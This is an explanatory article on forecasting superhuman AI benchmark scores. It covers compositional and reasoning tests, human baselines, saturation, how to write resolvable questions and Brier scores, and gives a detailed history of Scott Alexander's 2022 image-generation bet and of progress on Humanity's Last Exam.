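# Forecasting when AI will reach superhuman scores on compositional and reasoning benchmarks: the arguments and the track record

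## What is being forecast and how a forecast is scored

Forecasting AI benchmark scores means predicting how well AI systems will do on a fixed test by a given date. Researchers, bloggers and professional forecasters have made such predictions publicly since 2021, some of them as bets, and often with deadlines a year away or less. Many predict when AI will outscore people on tests of compositionality or of reasoning more broadly. The compositionality tests include the picture prompts used in a three-year bet that began in 2022, and the broader reasoning tests include competition mathematics and the ARC-AGI puzzles. People have often disagreed about who was right because they interpreted the forecast differently.

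### Compositional tests and reasoning tests

Compositionality is the ability to understand or build a whole from its parts and the way they are combined. For example, *Winoground*, by Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, pairs two photographs with the captions "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants". Because the captions contain the same words, a system that only detects plants and a lightbulb cannot match them to the photographs. It must also recognize which thing surrounds the other.

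A language example is SCAN, a 2018 test by Lake and Baroni in which a system translates short commands into sequences of actions. *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks* (2019) describes a version in which the training data include "run twice" and "walk and look", but "jump" appears only on its own. The system must then carry out "jump twice". Neural networks failed badly at this, though a learner that has only seen "jump" alone could reasonably conclude that the word does not combine with others. *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models* (2022) reports that a large language model solved SCAN from a prompt with 14 worked examples, less than 0.1% of the training data that earlier methods used.

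Competition mathematics also requires combining steps, but a wrong answer could instead come from failing to recall a theorem, choosing the wrong strategy, or making a slip in a long derivation. In a compositional test, the parts are easy and the difficulty is in how they are arranged. This affects what counts as a "superhuman" score. Most people find the lightbulb captions trivial, so a system needs a close to perfect score to beat them. On contest problems, a system can beat the average adult while still missing many of them, because most people would do poorly. A forecaster who means "better than medal-winning students" therefore has to specify that.

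### Benchmarks, human baselines and saturation

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes benchmarks as proxies for real-world performance, and adds that developers optimize for a metric once it is published. Forecasters usually predict the highest credible score that will have been published on a benchmark by a given date.

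Developers choose which results to publish, which can distort the record. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 report no score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects, or on MATH-500, a set of competition math problems. Earlier systems had already scored near the maximum on both. The best published score on an older test can therefore stay the same while systems improve, so forecasters also have to consider whether developers will still run the test.

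The human baseline is the score of a stated group of people on the same tasks. A superhuman score is a score above that baseline on one benchmark, so it means little if the baseline is unreliable. SuperGLUE, a collection of ten language tasks from 2019, shows how unreliable a baseline can be. By 2023 AI systems had passed the human score on six of the ten. In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) examined how the benchmark's creators had obtained the human scores. On almost every task, people had answered only a small sample of the questions the machines answered, in one case 3% of them. On one task the human score was a majority vote of five annotators, which usually scores higher than the average member of the group, while on another it was an average of individual scores. The annotators on a reading task earned about $3.60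 an hour, and such low pay may have given them little reason to concentrate.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes comparing AI with a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education and work under the same instructions and with the same tools. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, calls for evaluators to report the number of participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited, and any differences between the human and machine tests. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) criticizes test suites that claim to measure human-like performance but include no human data.

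Saturation is the point at which the best systems score so near the ceiling that the benchmark no longer tells them apart. Passing people is a separate event, because several systems can all be above the human baseline and still differ clearly from one another. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, put a number on saturation. They take the gap between the best and the fifth-best score, divide it by the sampling error one would expect in that gap, and call the ratio $R$. The saturation index is

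$$S = \exp(-R^2),$$

which is close to 1 when chance alone could explain the gap. Suppose a test has 400 items and the two systems score 97% and 95%. Under their formula the sampling error is about 6.2 points, so $R$ is 0.32 and $S$ is 0.90. With scores of 75% and 55%, $S$ drops to 0.16.

Of the 60 text benchmarks that Akhtar and colleagues examined, 29 had an index of 0.7 or more. That count depends on how the formula adjusts for test size. To keep very large tests from dominating, it uses the square root of the number of items, so a test of 400 items is treated as if it had 20. When the researchers varied this assumption, fewer than a quarter of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of five bands, though the ranking of the benchmarks changed much less. A high index can also mean that the leading systems are stuck at similar low scores, which the paper calls stagnation. In that case, a new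 kind of model may spread the scores out again.

### The five parts of a usable forecast

FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up* gives the example of a question about whether Waymo, a robotaxi company, will "expand" to London. Waymo might announce its plans months before it gets permission to test its cars there, and carry its first paying customer months after that, but the question doesn't specify which of these counts. Forecasts about AI go wrong in the same way, so a usable one has to name the test, the threshold, the date, the rules of measurement and the judge. The judge's decision on how the question turned out is called the resolution.

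A claim made on 7 October 2026 that "AI will have superhuman reasoning within a year" would fail what Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* call the clairvoyance test, after the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock. Someone who could see the future perfectly still couldn't say whether the claim had come true, because it doesn't specify which people AI must outperform or on which problems. The table uses an invented benchmark, Test R, to turn the claim into a question that has an answer.

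| Part | In the vague claim | In the resolvable question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test | "reasoning" | The 500 unpublished problems of Test R, version 1 |
| Threshold | "superhuman" | Above 82%, the mean score of 200 adults on the same problems |
| Date | "within a year" | Result published by 23:59 UTC on 7 October 2027 |
| Rules of measurement | none | Any AI system on public sale; one attempt per problem; no human help; at most $10 per problem; mean of three runs |
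| Judge | none | Test R's maintainers run the systems; a named arbiter settles disputes |

Changing any row can change the answer. If a majority vote of the same 200 adults reaches 91%, a system that scores 86% is superhuman by the other baseline but not by this one. The rules matter just as much, because a model's score depends on its harness, the software that manages its prompts, memory, tools and attempts during the test. The same model might score 79% with a bare prompt and 86% with a harness that lets it check its work, so a question that doesn't specify the harness can lead to a dispute.

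The question also needs rules for mundane problems. The maintainers of Test R might find errors in the answer key, or run out of money and stop testing. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, advises question writers to plan for such failures and to name a fallback source. Here the question could specify that only version 1 counts and that it resolves "no" if nobody publishes a qualifying run. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet between Michael Dickens and Buck Shlegeris on whether a restaurant would "regularly" sell a cultured-meat item for under $100 by the end of 2021. The terms were so loose that the two needed an arbiter. Professional question writers also have trouble. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) puts the share of questions that Metaculus has had to annul at about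 8%.

Making the question this precise means it is now about Test R and no longer about reasoning. The checklist for Metaculus moderators includes whether a headline covers more or less than the resolution criteria. With the criteria used here, "Will AI beat the average adult on Test R?" would pass, but "Will AI reason better than humans?" would be too broad. For broad topics, the platform's guidelines recommend asking several narrow questions instead of a single broad one.

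### Probabilities, intervals and the Brier score

A point forecast is a single value, such as "the best score on Test R will be 78%", and doesn't show how unsure the forecaster is. A probability distribution shows this by spreading the forecaster's belief over all the possible scores. For example, a forecaster might give a 10% chance to a score below 66%, a 50% chance to a score above 78%, and a 10% chance to a score above 90%. The range from 66% to 90% is then an 80% credible interval, meaning the forecaster gives an 80% chance that the outcome will fall inside it. The same distribution also gives a probability for the yes-or-no question, with about a one-in-three chance of a score above 82%. Very little of the distribution should lie below today's record, because the best published score rarely falls unless someone withdraws or corrects a result.

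Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. When a calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them occur, and about 80% of the forecaster's 80% intervals contain the outcome. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) checked 85 rain forecasts in this way. When the forecast chance of rain was 80% or more, rain fell only about half the time. The forecasters were overconfident, although rain was more frequent when they gave it a higher probability.

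Calibration alone doesn't make a forecaster useful. *Calibeating* (2022) gives the example of a place where it rains every other day. One forecaster gives a 100% chance of rain before each wet day and 0% before each dry day, while another gives 50% every day. Both are calibrated, but only the first helps people decide whether to carry an umbrella.

The Brier score separates the two. For a stated probability $p$ and an outcome $x$, where $x$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, the score is

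$$(p - x)^2,$$

and lower is better. A forecaster who gives 90% to an event that fails scores $0.9^2 = 0.81$. One who gave it 60% scores $0.6^2 = 0.36$. Had the event happened, they would have scored 0.01 and 0.16. Someone who always says 50% gets 0.25 every time, as the second rain forecaster does, while the first gets a perfect 0.

Squaring the error has a useful consequence: forecasters do best, on average, by stating what they actually believe. If the forecaster's true belief is $q$, the score they should expect from announcing $p$ is

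$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

The forecaster can't change the second term, and the first is zero only when $p = q$. Someone who believes 70% and says 70% expects a score of 0.21; if they say 90% to sound bold, they expect 0.25. *Skill of data based predictions versus dynamical models* (2013) gives the usual name for a rule with this property, "strictly proper".

Published scores may be double the figures above, because Brier's original formula adds the errors for "rain" and "no rain" and so runs from 0 to 2. A score also means little without something to compare it with. In Brier's own example of ten forecasts, rain fell three times and the forecaster scored 0.19 on the doubled scale. Forecasting 30% every time would have scored 0.42, and the forecaster's lower score is evidence of skill.

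A single outcome is very weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. Suppose an event has a 60% chance of happening, and one forecaster says 60% while another says 70%. Three times out of five the event happens, and the forecaster who said 70% gets the better score. Telling the two apart takes many questions. *Comparing two forecasters in an ideal world*, by a Metaculus employee, simulates tournaments between a forecaster who always knows the true probability and rivals who make random errors. A rival who was off by 6.5 percentage points on average still won about 24% of the 50-question tournaments. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, by a participant in the original Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting study, estimates that it takes on the order of 100 questions to tell consistently accurate forecasters from lucky ones.

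AI benchmarks make this even harder. The questions in the simulation were independent, but one strong new model can raise the best score on ten benchmarks in the same week, so ten correct forecasts may amount to only one correct prediction.

### Three different claims

Suppose a system scores 86% on Test R in June 2027 and the question resolves "yes". The system has then achieved a superhuman score under the stated rules. Showing that it is generally competent at reasoning would require evidence from problems unlike those in Test R. Calling it human-level AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is a much larger claim about a wide range of abilities. *Best practices for question writing* lists "AGI" among the terms too ambiguous to use in a forecasting question without further definition.

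People easily mistake success on a specific test for mastery of a general ability. In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus accepts that the blogger Scott Alexander won his bet on a fixed set of image prompts, but objects to concluding from this that "AI has mastered compositionality". He considers that a textbook case of inferring the whole from a part.

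Quite a narrow system can get a superhuman score, as results on SuperGLUE show. On its task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, people scored 93.6% and the best of the leading specialised systems scored 96.0%. ChatGPT could do far more things than any of those systems, but it scored 85.2% in the early-2023 results that Declerck and colleagues cite.

The three claims constrain one another in one direction. If human-level AI, once on public sale, would be certain to pass Test R under the stated rules, then a forecaster who gives a one-in-three chance of a pass by October 2027 cannot consistently give a higher chance that human-level AI will be on sale and tested by that date. But the forecaster could consistently raise the chance of a pass to 95% and leave the chance of human-level AI at 2%.

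## The 2022 bet on image composition

In June 2022 OpenAI's new image generator, DALL-E 2, made impressive pictures but couldn't follow complicated instructions. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, had asked it for a stained-glass scene of a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder. One result showed a library with a stained-glass window, and another showed a creature half woman and half raven. Alexander guessed that a slightly better language model would fix most of these errors, and he expected them to go away "with a few months of future research".

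One of his commenters, Vitor, thought this was naive. Vitor blamed the errors on the lack of any internal model of the world, and said language models failed in the same way whenever a request left little room for interpretation. "Truly solving this issue seems AI-complete to me," he wrote, meaning as hard as building human-level AI. He offered to bet on it and asked for ideas on how to make the dispute checkable.

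### The terms

Alexander proposed the terms, which Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* reprints. On 1 June 2025 the two would take the best image generator of the day, with Alexander choosing which, and have it make ten images of each of these scenes:

1. Stained glass: a woman in a library, a raven on her shoulder, and a key in the raven's mouth.
2. Oil painting: a man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat.
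3. Digital art: a child riding a llama through a desert, with a bell on the llama's tail.
4. 3D render: an astronaut in space holding a fox that is wearing lipstick.
5. Pixel art: a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball.

A prompt passed if at least one of its ten images was "correct in every particular", and Alexander needed three passes to win. The loser would pay $100, and the writer Gwern would settle any disagreement. (Surge AI, a data-labelling company that later graded some of the images, puts the stake at $3,000, but the terms of the bet set it at $100.) Because the stakes were even, we can infer only that each man thought he was more likely than not to win.

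These terms don't require much reliability. A generator that gets a scene right only 7% of the time has a better than even chance of passing, because $1 - 0.93^{10} \approx 0.52$. But a single weak detail can make a generator likely to fail, and most of the later arguments were about such details. Suppose a scene has seven details, and a generator gets six of them right 95% of the time each but puts the bell on the llama's tail only 1% of the time. If the errors are independent, its chance of producing at least one perfect image in ten tries is about 7%. Making the other six details flawless would raise that only to about 10%, while getting the bell right 10% of the time would raise it to 53%.

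The terms also had no human baseline. A competent illustrator could draw all five scenes, so the bet tested whether AI would catch up with people on an easy task, and a win would not show superhuman performance.

### The judgings

Alexander graded several of the rounds himself. Edwin Chen, who runs Surge AI, had his company's raters grade two of them, and an author on the forum LessWrong graded one generator independently. Gwern ruled only on the last round.

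| Date | Generator | Graded by | Passed | What decided it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | Alexander | 0 of 5 | Right objects, wrongly combined; the farmer stood outside the cathedral |
| September 2022 | Imagen | Alexander | 3 of 5 | Accepted the cat, the llama and a "farmer" in a small hat |
| September 2022 | Imagen | Surge's raters | 1 of 5 | Only the cat; no clear bell on the tail, no recognizable farmer |
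| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | Surge's raters | 2 of 5 | Cat and farmer; the fox was close; no bell on the tail, no key in the raven's mouth |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | LessWrong author | 4 of 5 | Only the raven failed |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | Alexander | 3 of 5 | Bell now on the tail; no lipstick on the fox, no stained glass for the raven |
| June 2025 | ChatGPT (4o) | Alexander, confirmed by Gwern | 5 of 5 | Gwern accepted the ball as red despite a yellow tint over the image |

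Alexander claimed victory after three months, and Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2022) released an audio version of the claim on 13 September. He had persuaded Google to run his prompts on two image generators, Parti and Imagen, to which it tightly restricted access. Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* reports that Parti passed two prompts and got a third right in its eleventh image, one past the limit. Imagen passed three by his count. Google had announced Imagen in May 2022, so he concluded that AI had probably reached the required level before he made the bet.

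Google didn't let Imagen depict people, so Alexander replaced everyone in the prompts with robots. The robot farmer's only farmer-like feature was a little hat, but Alexander accepted it because he thought the switch to robots had made the prompt harder.

Many of Alexander's readers objected, and Chen asked ten of his raters to judge each image. Surge AI reports that nine of the ten accepted the best cat picture. They split five to five on the best llama picture, because the supposed bell looked like a globe and some weren't sure it was attached to the llama. The raven sat on the robot's head instead of its shoulder, and none of the raters saw a farmer. One more vote for the llama would not have changed the verdict against Alexander, since it would have given him only two of the three passes he needed.

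Chen's team also asked raters to guess the prompts from the pictures alone. Nobody who described the fox mentioned lipstick. But this standard is much harder than the one in the bet, and even the cat prompt might have failed it. In the published descriptions of a cat picture, raters placed the robot on a stage and never in a factory. Surge also had 20 raters compare Imagen with DALL-E without knowing which was which. They preferred Imagen on three prompts and DALL-E on two, a much smaller gap than the three passes to none that Alexander had counted. Alexander withdrew his claim and agreed to wait for the deadline.

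The January 2024 round was much closer. Chen (2024), in *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet*, reports that of DALL-E 3's ten images for each prompt, nine passed for the cat, two for the farmer, and none for the llama, the raven or the fox. The farmer pictures mostly failed because the basketball looked orange. All 50 images from Midjourney, a rival generator, failed.

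Two of DALL-E 3's fox pictures nearly passed, and either would have given Alexander his third prompt and ended the bet. In one, the fox wore red lipstick but floated in front of the astronaut. In the other, the astronaut held the fox, but the red at its mouth didn't look like lipstick. When Chen showed the second picture to people who hadn't seen the prompt, one took the red for a cherry and another for a tongue. The terms said "every particular", so Chen had good grounds for refusing both pictures, though a slightly more lenient judge could have accepted one.

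By December 2024 the bet had no outside judge, and Alexander had tried to reach Chen without success. The LessWrong author had made only four images per prompt with Google's Imagen 3, instead of the ten the terms allowed, and thought four of the five prompts had already passed. Alexander, who seems to have been looking at the same images, counted three because he thought the fox had no lipstick. Either count would have been enough for Alexander to win, but after his retraction in 2022 he let the bet run to its deadline.

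On 1 June 2025 a reader ran the prompts through OpenAI's GPT-4o image generator in ChatGPT, which got all five right on the first try. Gwern agreed that Alexander had "clearly won" and discussed only one detail, the color of the ball. If he had rejected that image, the score would still have been four out of five, so this result, unlike the one in January 2024, didn't depend on a single detail.

Alexander wrongly gives the generator's release date as May 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025) is dated 25 March, and the programmer Simon Willison recorded the same day that paying ChatGPT customers could already use it. The winning system was therefore available about 33 months after the bet began and 68 days before the deadline. It may have existed in some form well before that. Willison (2025), in *Introducing 4o Image Generation*, notes that OpenAI had shown impressive sample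 images from GPT-4o in May 2024, more than ten months before customers could make their own. Nobody outside the company could run the five prompts on it then, so we don't know whether it would have passed.

Vitor conceded but complained that Alexander had changed the terms to get around the generators' limits, claimed victory, withdrawn the claim and then claimed victory again, all without consulting him. The 2025 post says the two had agreed to let robots stand in for people, but Alexander later accepted the complaint and apologized in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 390*. The substitution did not affect the outcome, because the 2025 images showed people. Marcus also accepted the result, but not Alexander's broader conclusion.

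### Forecasts of a win in 2023

While the bet was still open, Alexander's yearly prediction contest for 2023 included it among 50 questions, as whether an image model would win the bet that year "to Edwin Chen's satisfaction". The same question ran on Metaculus and on Manifold, a prediction market where people trade with play money. Chen's verdict in January 2024 settled it as "no".

Two figures for this question are in circulation, from different sources. Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022) shows a community forecast of 90% from 85 forecasters. The question opened on 22 December 2022 and closed on 31 December 2023. Metaculus doesn't date the 90%, but it normally displays the last community forecast on a closed question, so the figure is probably from the end of December 2023.

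In his account of the bet, Alexander writes that prediction market users had given him a 62% chance of winning that year. *2023 prediction evaluations*, a trader's review of the contest questions, gives 62% as the current price, with the year over and the market "waiting for the judge". That dates the figure to early January 2024, almost certainly on Manifold, where the trader had bet on this question, and not to early 2023, when people were entering the contest (the deadlines were 10 January and 1 February, according to jbreffle (2024), in *ACX 2023 prediction contest*). In mid-February 2023, the same trader bet against Alexander and filled another user's standing order at 71%, so the price then was at least about that high.

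The table gives each forecast's Brier score and the score it would have received if Chen had accepted one of the two fox pictures.

| Forecast | Probability of a win | Brier score | Score if the fox had passed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Manifold, mid-February 2023 | about 71% | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| Metaculus, probably end of December 2023 | 90% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| Manifold, early January 2024 | 62% | 0.38 | 0.14 |

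All three scored worse than 0.25, the score for a forecast of 50%. But the last column shows that a different ruling on the fox in one picture would have given Metaculus the best score of the three instead of the worst. This one question is also weak evidence about the two platforms. Across all 50 questions, Metaculus would have placed in the 99.5th percentile of contestants and Manifold in the 89th, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Who Predicted 2023?* (2024).

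The later Manifold price, and probably the Metaculus figure too, is weak evidence of how people expected AI to progress. By the end of December anyone could try the prompts on DALL-E 3, so the remaining uncertainty was mostly about how strict Chen would be. The trader made two images for each prompt and found one clear pass, one that could go either way, one that more attempts might fix, and two that looked hopeless.

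Chen's 2022 evaluation was good evidence of how he would judge the pictures. The trader agreed with Chen that Alexander hadn't won in 2022, but noticed that Chen's raters had been asking whether a stranger could work out the prompt from the picture. A judge who thinks that way will reject many pictures that roughly match the description. The trader bet against a win for this reason, which was public ten months before the question closed. A forecaster who was 90% sure that some generator would produce three arguably correct scenes, and who gave Chen a 60% chance of accepting them, should have put the chance of a win at 54%.

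### How long each prompt took

Alexander was right about the three-year deadline. His looser prediction that such problems would go away within "a few months" was wrong, at least for these prompts, and so was his claim to have won after three months. All three came from the same optimism about AI progress, and Chen shared much of it. His company wrote in 2022 that future models would soon get the five prompts right, and in January 2024 he was still confident that Alexander would win by 2025. The two mainly disagreed about whether Alexander had already won.

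The cat scene passed in September 2022, three months into the bet. The farmer passed in January 2024, after 19 months. The llama passed in December 2024, after 30 months, though only by the grading of Alexander and the LessWrong author. The raven passed in June 2025, and so did the fox if one accepts Alexander's stricter reading of the December pictures. These are test dates, so a generator may have been able to draw a scene months before anyone checked.

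DALL-E 2's pictures in June 2022 already contained most of what the prompts asked for, including astronauts, foxes and lipstick, but the lipstick was sometimes on the astronaut instead of the fox. It took nearly three more years for image models to draw an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, and a raven with a key in its mouth. An observer in September 2022 who saw one pass in three months and assumed that pace would continue would have expected the third pass, and the end of the bet, by March 2023. The third pass came at least 21 months after that.

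## The case for expecting superhuman scores within a year

Alexander's "few months" became three years for the slowest prompts, but he still saw his win as support for his general view of AI. In 2025 he wrote in Astral Codex Ten that each time people had named something AI could never do without real understanding, "the AI has accomplished it with better pattern-matching". Others have given further reasons to expect fast progress, and together they make this argument:

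1. Understanding is pattern-matching at greater depth, so no task has a special barrier around it.
2. Once researchers publish a benchmark, AI developers work to raise their scores on it.
3. Hard benchmarks have recently lasted only months.
4. Scores rise fastest once they leave the floor, so a low score that has started to climb will soon be high.

If all four premises are true, AI could reach superhuman scores within a year on a test where the best system scores 10% today. The first premise only removes a reason for thinking AI will never get there, so the case for it happening within a year depends on the other three.

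### Shallow and deep patterns

Alexander describes AI progress as a move "from matching shallow patterns to deeper patterns". He says we call it real understanding when the patterns are as deep as the ones people can match. He qualifies this by saying that people are still much better at a certain kind of mental agency, but he considers that a difference in degree, not in kind. On this view, an image generator that puts the lipstick on the astronaut has learned that lipstick usually goes on people, and a better model will also learn to track who the prompt says is wearing it, without needing a new faculty.

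In Alexander's follow-up test, the generator that had just passed all five prompts failed when he combined several of them into one picture of a fox wearing lipstick, with a basketball under its arm, a newspaper with a specified headline, and a raven on its shoulder holding a key. He compares this to a person trying to remember a long request after hearing it once, though he admits that he can't prove the analogy and that the prompt remains available to the generator throughout. He expects the problem to go away when systems can draw part of a picture, check the prompt and continue. But he thinks this may take new skills, which developers might have to add by hand. If so, the first premise could be true and a one-year deadline could still be much too short.

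*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam. The prompts came in families of four. The top five models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when a model had to succeed across a whole family. Random errors would produce most of that drop, since a model that is right 97% of the time would get four in a row right about 89% of the time ($0.97^4 \approx 0.89$). The failures look more like scattered slips than a missing ability, which fits Alexander's view.

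The kinds of errors the models made fit this argument less well. Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and letting the models reason for longer helped much less with perception than with text. Even if no barrier is permanent, some abilities can lag well behind others, so anyone forecasting superhuman scores within a year needs to know which abilities a test depends on.

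### Benchmarks as targets

The second premise comes largely from critics of benchmarks. One of their examples is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions released in January 2025. An article from the University of Sydney (2026) describes AI developers as "cramming for the exam" and argues that this only makes a model better at the specific test, whereas a student who crams also learns something. Cramming still raises the model's score, so this criticism is a reason to expect superhuman scores sooner, as well as to be less impressed by them.

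If targeting matters a lot, the benchmarks that developers report most often should saturate fastest. Across 60 text benchmarks, Akhtar and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between saturation and how often a benchmark appeared in developers' technical reports. Citations didn't predict saturation either, once they controlled for the benchmarks' age. But when they took benchmarks from developers' reports, they kept only those that appeared in at least five. The sample therefore has too few benchmarks that developers ignored for a proper comparison.

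The study also found no meaningful difference between benchmarks with public questions and private ones, which is surprising if developers train on the questions. But only four of the 60 benchmarks had private questions, so the study could easily have missed a real difference. The second premise is plausible, but this evidence doesn't show how much speed it adds.

### How long hard benchmarks last

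Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity's Last Exam*, wrote that models had been going "from near-zero to near-perfect performance in a short timeframe". In a recent example from Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), a new model, Claude Mythos, scored 80% on a test of keeping track of very long inputs, where earlier models had scored below 40%. But according to the same article, GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, showed "remarkable staying power" before it saturated.

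Evaluators also replace their tests often. *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the methodology page of the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, now lists Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA Diamond and the 2025 AIME mathematics contest as "Legacy Evaluations". That label doesn't prove that AI has beaten a test, because the list also includes old versions of tests whose newer versions the company still runs.

Individual examples can't show how long a typical benchmark lasts. The study by Akhtar and colleagues comes closer because it chose benchmarks without regard to whether models had already beaten them. The researchers took benchmarks from 61 documents that major developers released between January 2022 and November 2025, added other widely cited ones, and dropped any without reasonably current scores. The remaining 60 were between one month and nine and a half years old.

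Of the benchmarks released in the previous two years, 42.9% were saturated, meaning that their top models were too close to tell apart. Of those more than five years old, 54.5% were. So a new benchmark quite often saturates within two years. The difference between the age groups was not statistically significant on its own. In a statistical model that included age, test-set size, popularity, answer format and several other properties, age and test-set size had the most consistent effects. Older benchmarks tended to be more saturated, and those with larger test sets less.

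The result for size comes partly from how the index is defined. In the earlier example of two systems that score 97% and 95%, increasing the test from 400 questions to 40,000 would lower the index from 0.90 to 0.35. So the result doesn't show that people will keep their lead longer on large tests.

The age result comes from a snapshot of many benchmarks, so it can't show how long any one of them lasts. The sample leaves out old benchmarks without current scores. If developers stopped reporting some of these because models had beaten them, the remaining ones would make old benchmarks look harder than they were. An unsaturated benchmark may also already have superhuman scores, since the index compares models only with one another. Still, the third premise is too sweeping as a claim about hard benchmarks in general.

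### Two dated predictions

One such prediction, Alexander's "few months" remark of June 2022, can now be checked. It had no exact deadline, but after three months Surge's raters accepted only one of his five prompts.

Phan and colleagues made the other forecast in January 2025, when they wrote that it was "plausible that models could exceed 50% accuracy" on Humanity's Last Exam by the end of the year. OpenAI's o1 had scored 8.0%. The table shows how scores changed after that, using launch results from the paper, a leaderboard in Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), and three developer announcements: Doshi's *Gemini 3 Deep Think is now available in the Gemini app* (2025), OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) and Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think*.

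| Date | System | Without tools | With search and Python | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January 2025 | o1 | 8.0% | – | Phan and colleagues |
| 7 August 2025 | Leaderboard's top model | 25.3% | – | Scale AI |
| 4 December 2025 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 41.0% | – | Doshi |
| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 36.6% | 50.0% | OpenAI |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think, updated | 48.4% | – | Google |

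Without tools, models fell nine points short of the threshold. With tools, whether they exceeded it depends on rules that the prediction didn't include. GPT-5.2 Pro's 50.0% is rounded. If OpenAI ran all 2,500 questions once, the model answered 1,249, 1,250 or 1,251 correctly, and only 1,251 exceeds 50%. The rules would also need to cover whether a score on the text-only questions counts, since about 14% of the exam requires looking at an image. The score without tools seems fairer to use, because the organizers wanted questions that a quick web search couldn't answer and gave the launch models only a standard prompt.

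Phan and colleagues called a 50% benchmark score by December "plausible", which can't be graded as a forecast because it doesn't specify a probability. A miss would give a Brier score of 0.09 if "plausible" means a 30% chance, and 0.49 if it means 70%. A near miss is little evidence against their claim, though it does count against anyone who treated 50% by December as the expected result.

Scores kept rising after the deadline. In May 2026, LLM Stats' *Humanity's Last Exam*, a page that collects results for many models, listed Claude Mythos Preview first, with 64.7%. The model may have used tools, so its score isn't directly comparable with Google's 48.4%. In September 2026 the organizers released HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 of the questions, and by November the best model had scored about 80% on it.

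None of this was a prediction of superhuman scores. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* puts human experts' scores at around 90% in their own fields. No single person could come close to that across more than a hundred subjects, so models probably passed any individual human long ago while remaining behind a panel of specialists. Phan and colleagues also cautioned that a high score alone would not suggest artificial general intelligence or an ability to do independent research.

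### Leaving the floor

The fourth premise is based on a common model of test scores. If ability improves steadily and a test has questions of varied difficulty, the score tends to follow an S-shaped curve. In the simplest version, a score $s$ between 0 and 1 rises at the rate

$$\frac{ds}{dt} = k\,s(1-s),$$

where $k$ is the pace of progress. The rate is $0.09k$ at a score of 10% and $0.25k$ at 50%, so progress in the middle is nearly three times as fast as near the bottom.

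Scores on Humanity's Last Exam without tools loosely fit this. They rose by about 2.7 points a month from launch to August 2025, 4.0 from then until early December, and 3.2 from then until mid-February. However, Deep Think explores several hypotheses in parallel, so some of the rise in late 2025 may have come from more computation per question.

A forecaster in August 2025 would have been more accurate with a straight line than with the S-shaped curve. Extending a straight line from the two scores of 8.0% and 25.3% gives about 38% for the end of the year, while the S-shaped curve gives about 48%. The actual figure was 41%.

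The same curve also flattens near the top. At a constant pace of progress, going from 50% to 90% takes as long as going from 10% to 50%. Models took a little over a year to go from 8.0% to 48.4% without tools, so the curve implies roughly another year to reach the experts' 90%. A forecaster who saw scores start to rise and expected them to pass the experts within a year of launch would have been about a year too early.

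A benchmark's low starting scores can be misleading. Contributors to Humanity's Last Exam had to submit questions that several leading models failed. They made more than 70,000 attempts at writing such questions, and about 13,000 questions went on to human review. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the low launch scores were partly by design and that small changes near zero are weak evidence of progress. A new model that is no better overall, but fails on different questions, will score higher than the models used to filter the questions. Some of the initial rise in scores on such a test can therefore occur without any improvement in ability.

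### Exhausted and unexhausted kinds of test

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, gives a more specific version of the third premise. Its May 2026 review describes the usual reasoning benchmark as a set of text-only tasks that have easily graded answers, take human experts no more than several hours, and are harder for AI than for those experts. Epoch AI considers this combination now obsolete in science, mathematics and coding, but says that dropping any one of these features can still produce a useful test.

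Adding images is the easiest way to do this. Epoch's staff laid out and labeled the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture, gave AI systems the instruction manual, and asked which step first used each part. The top models got about 40% right. People seem able to do the task in well under half an hour, but Epoch had only informal trials and no firm human baseline.

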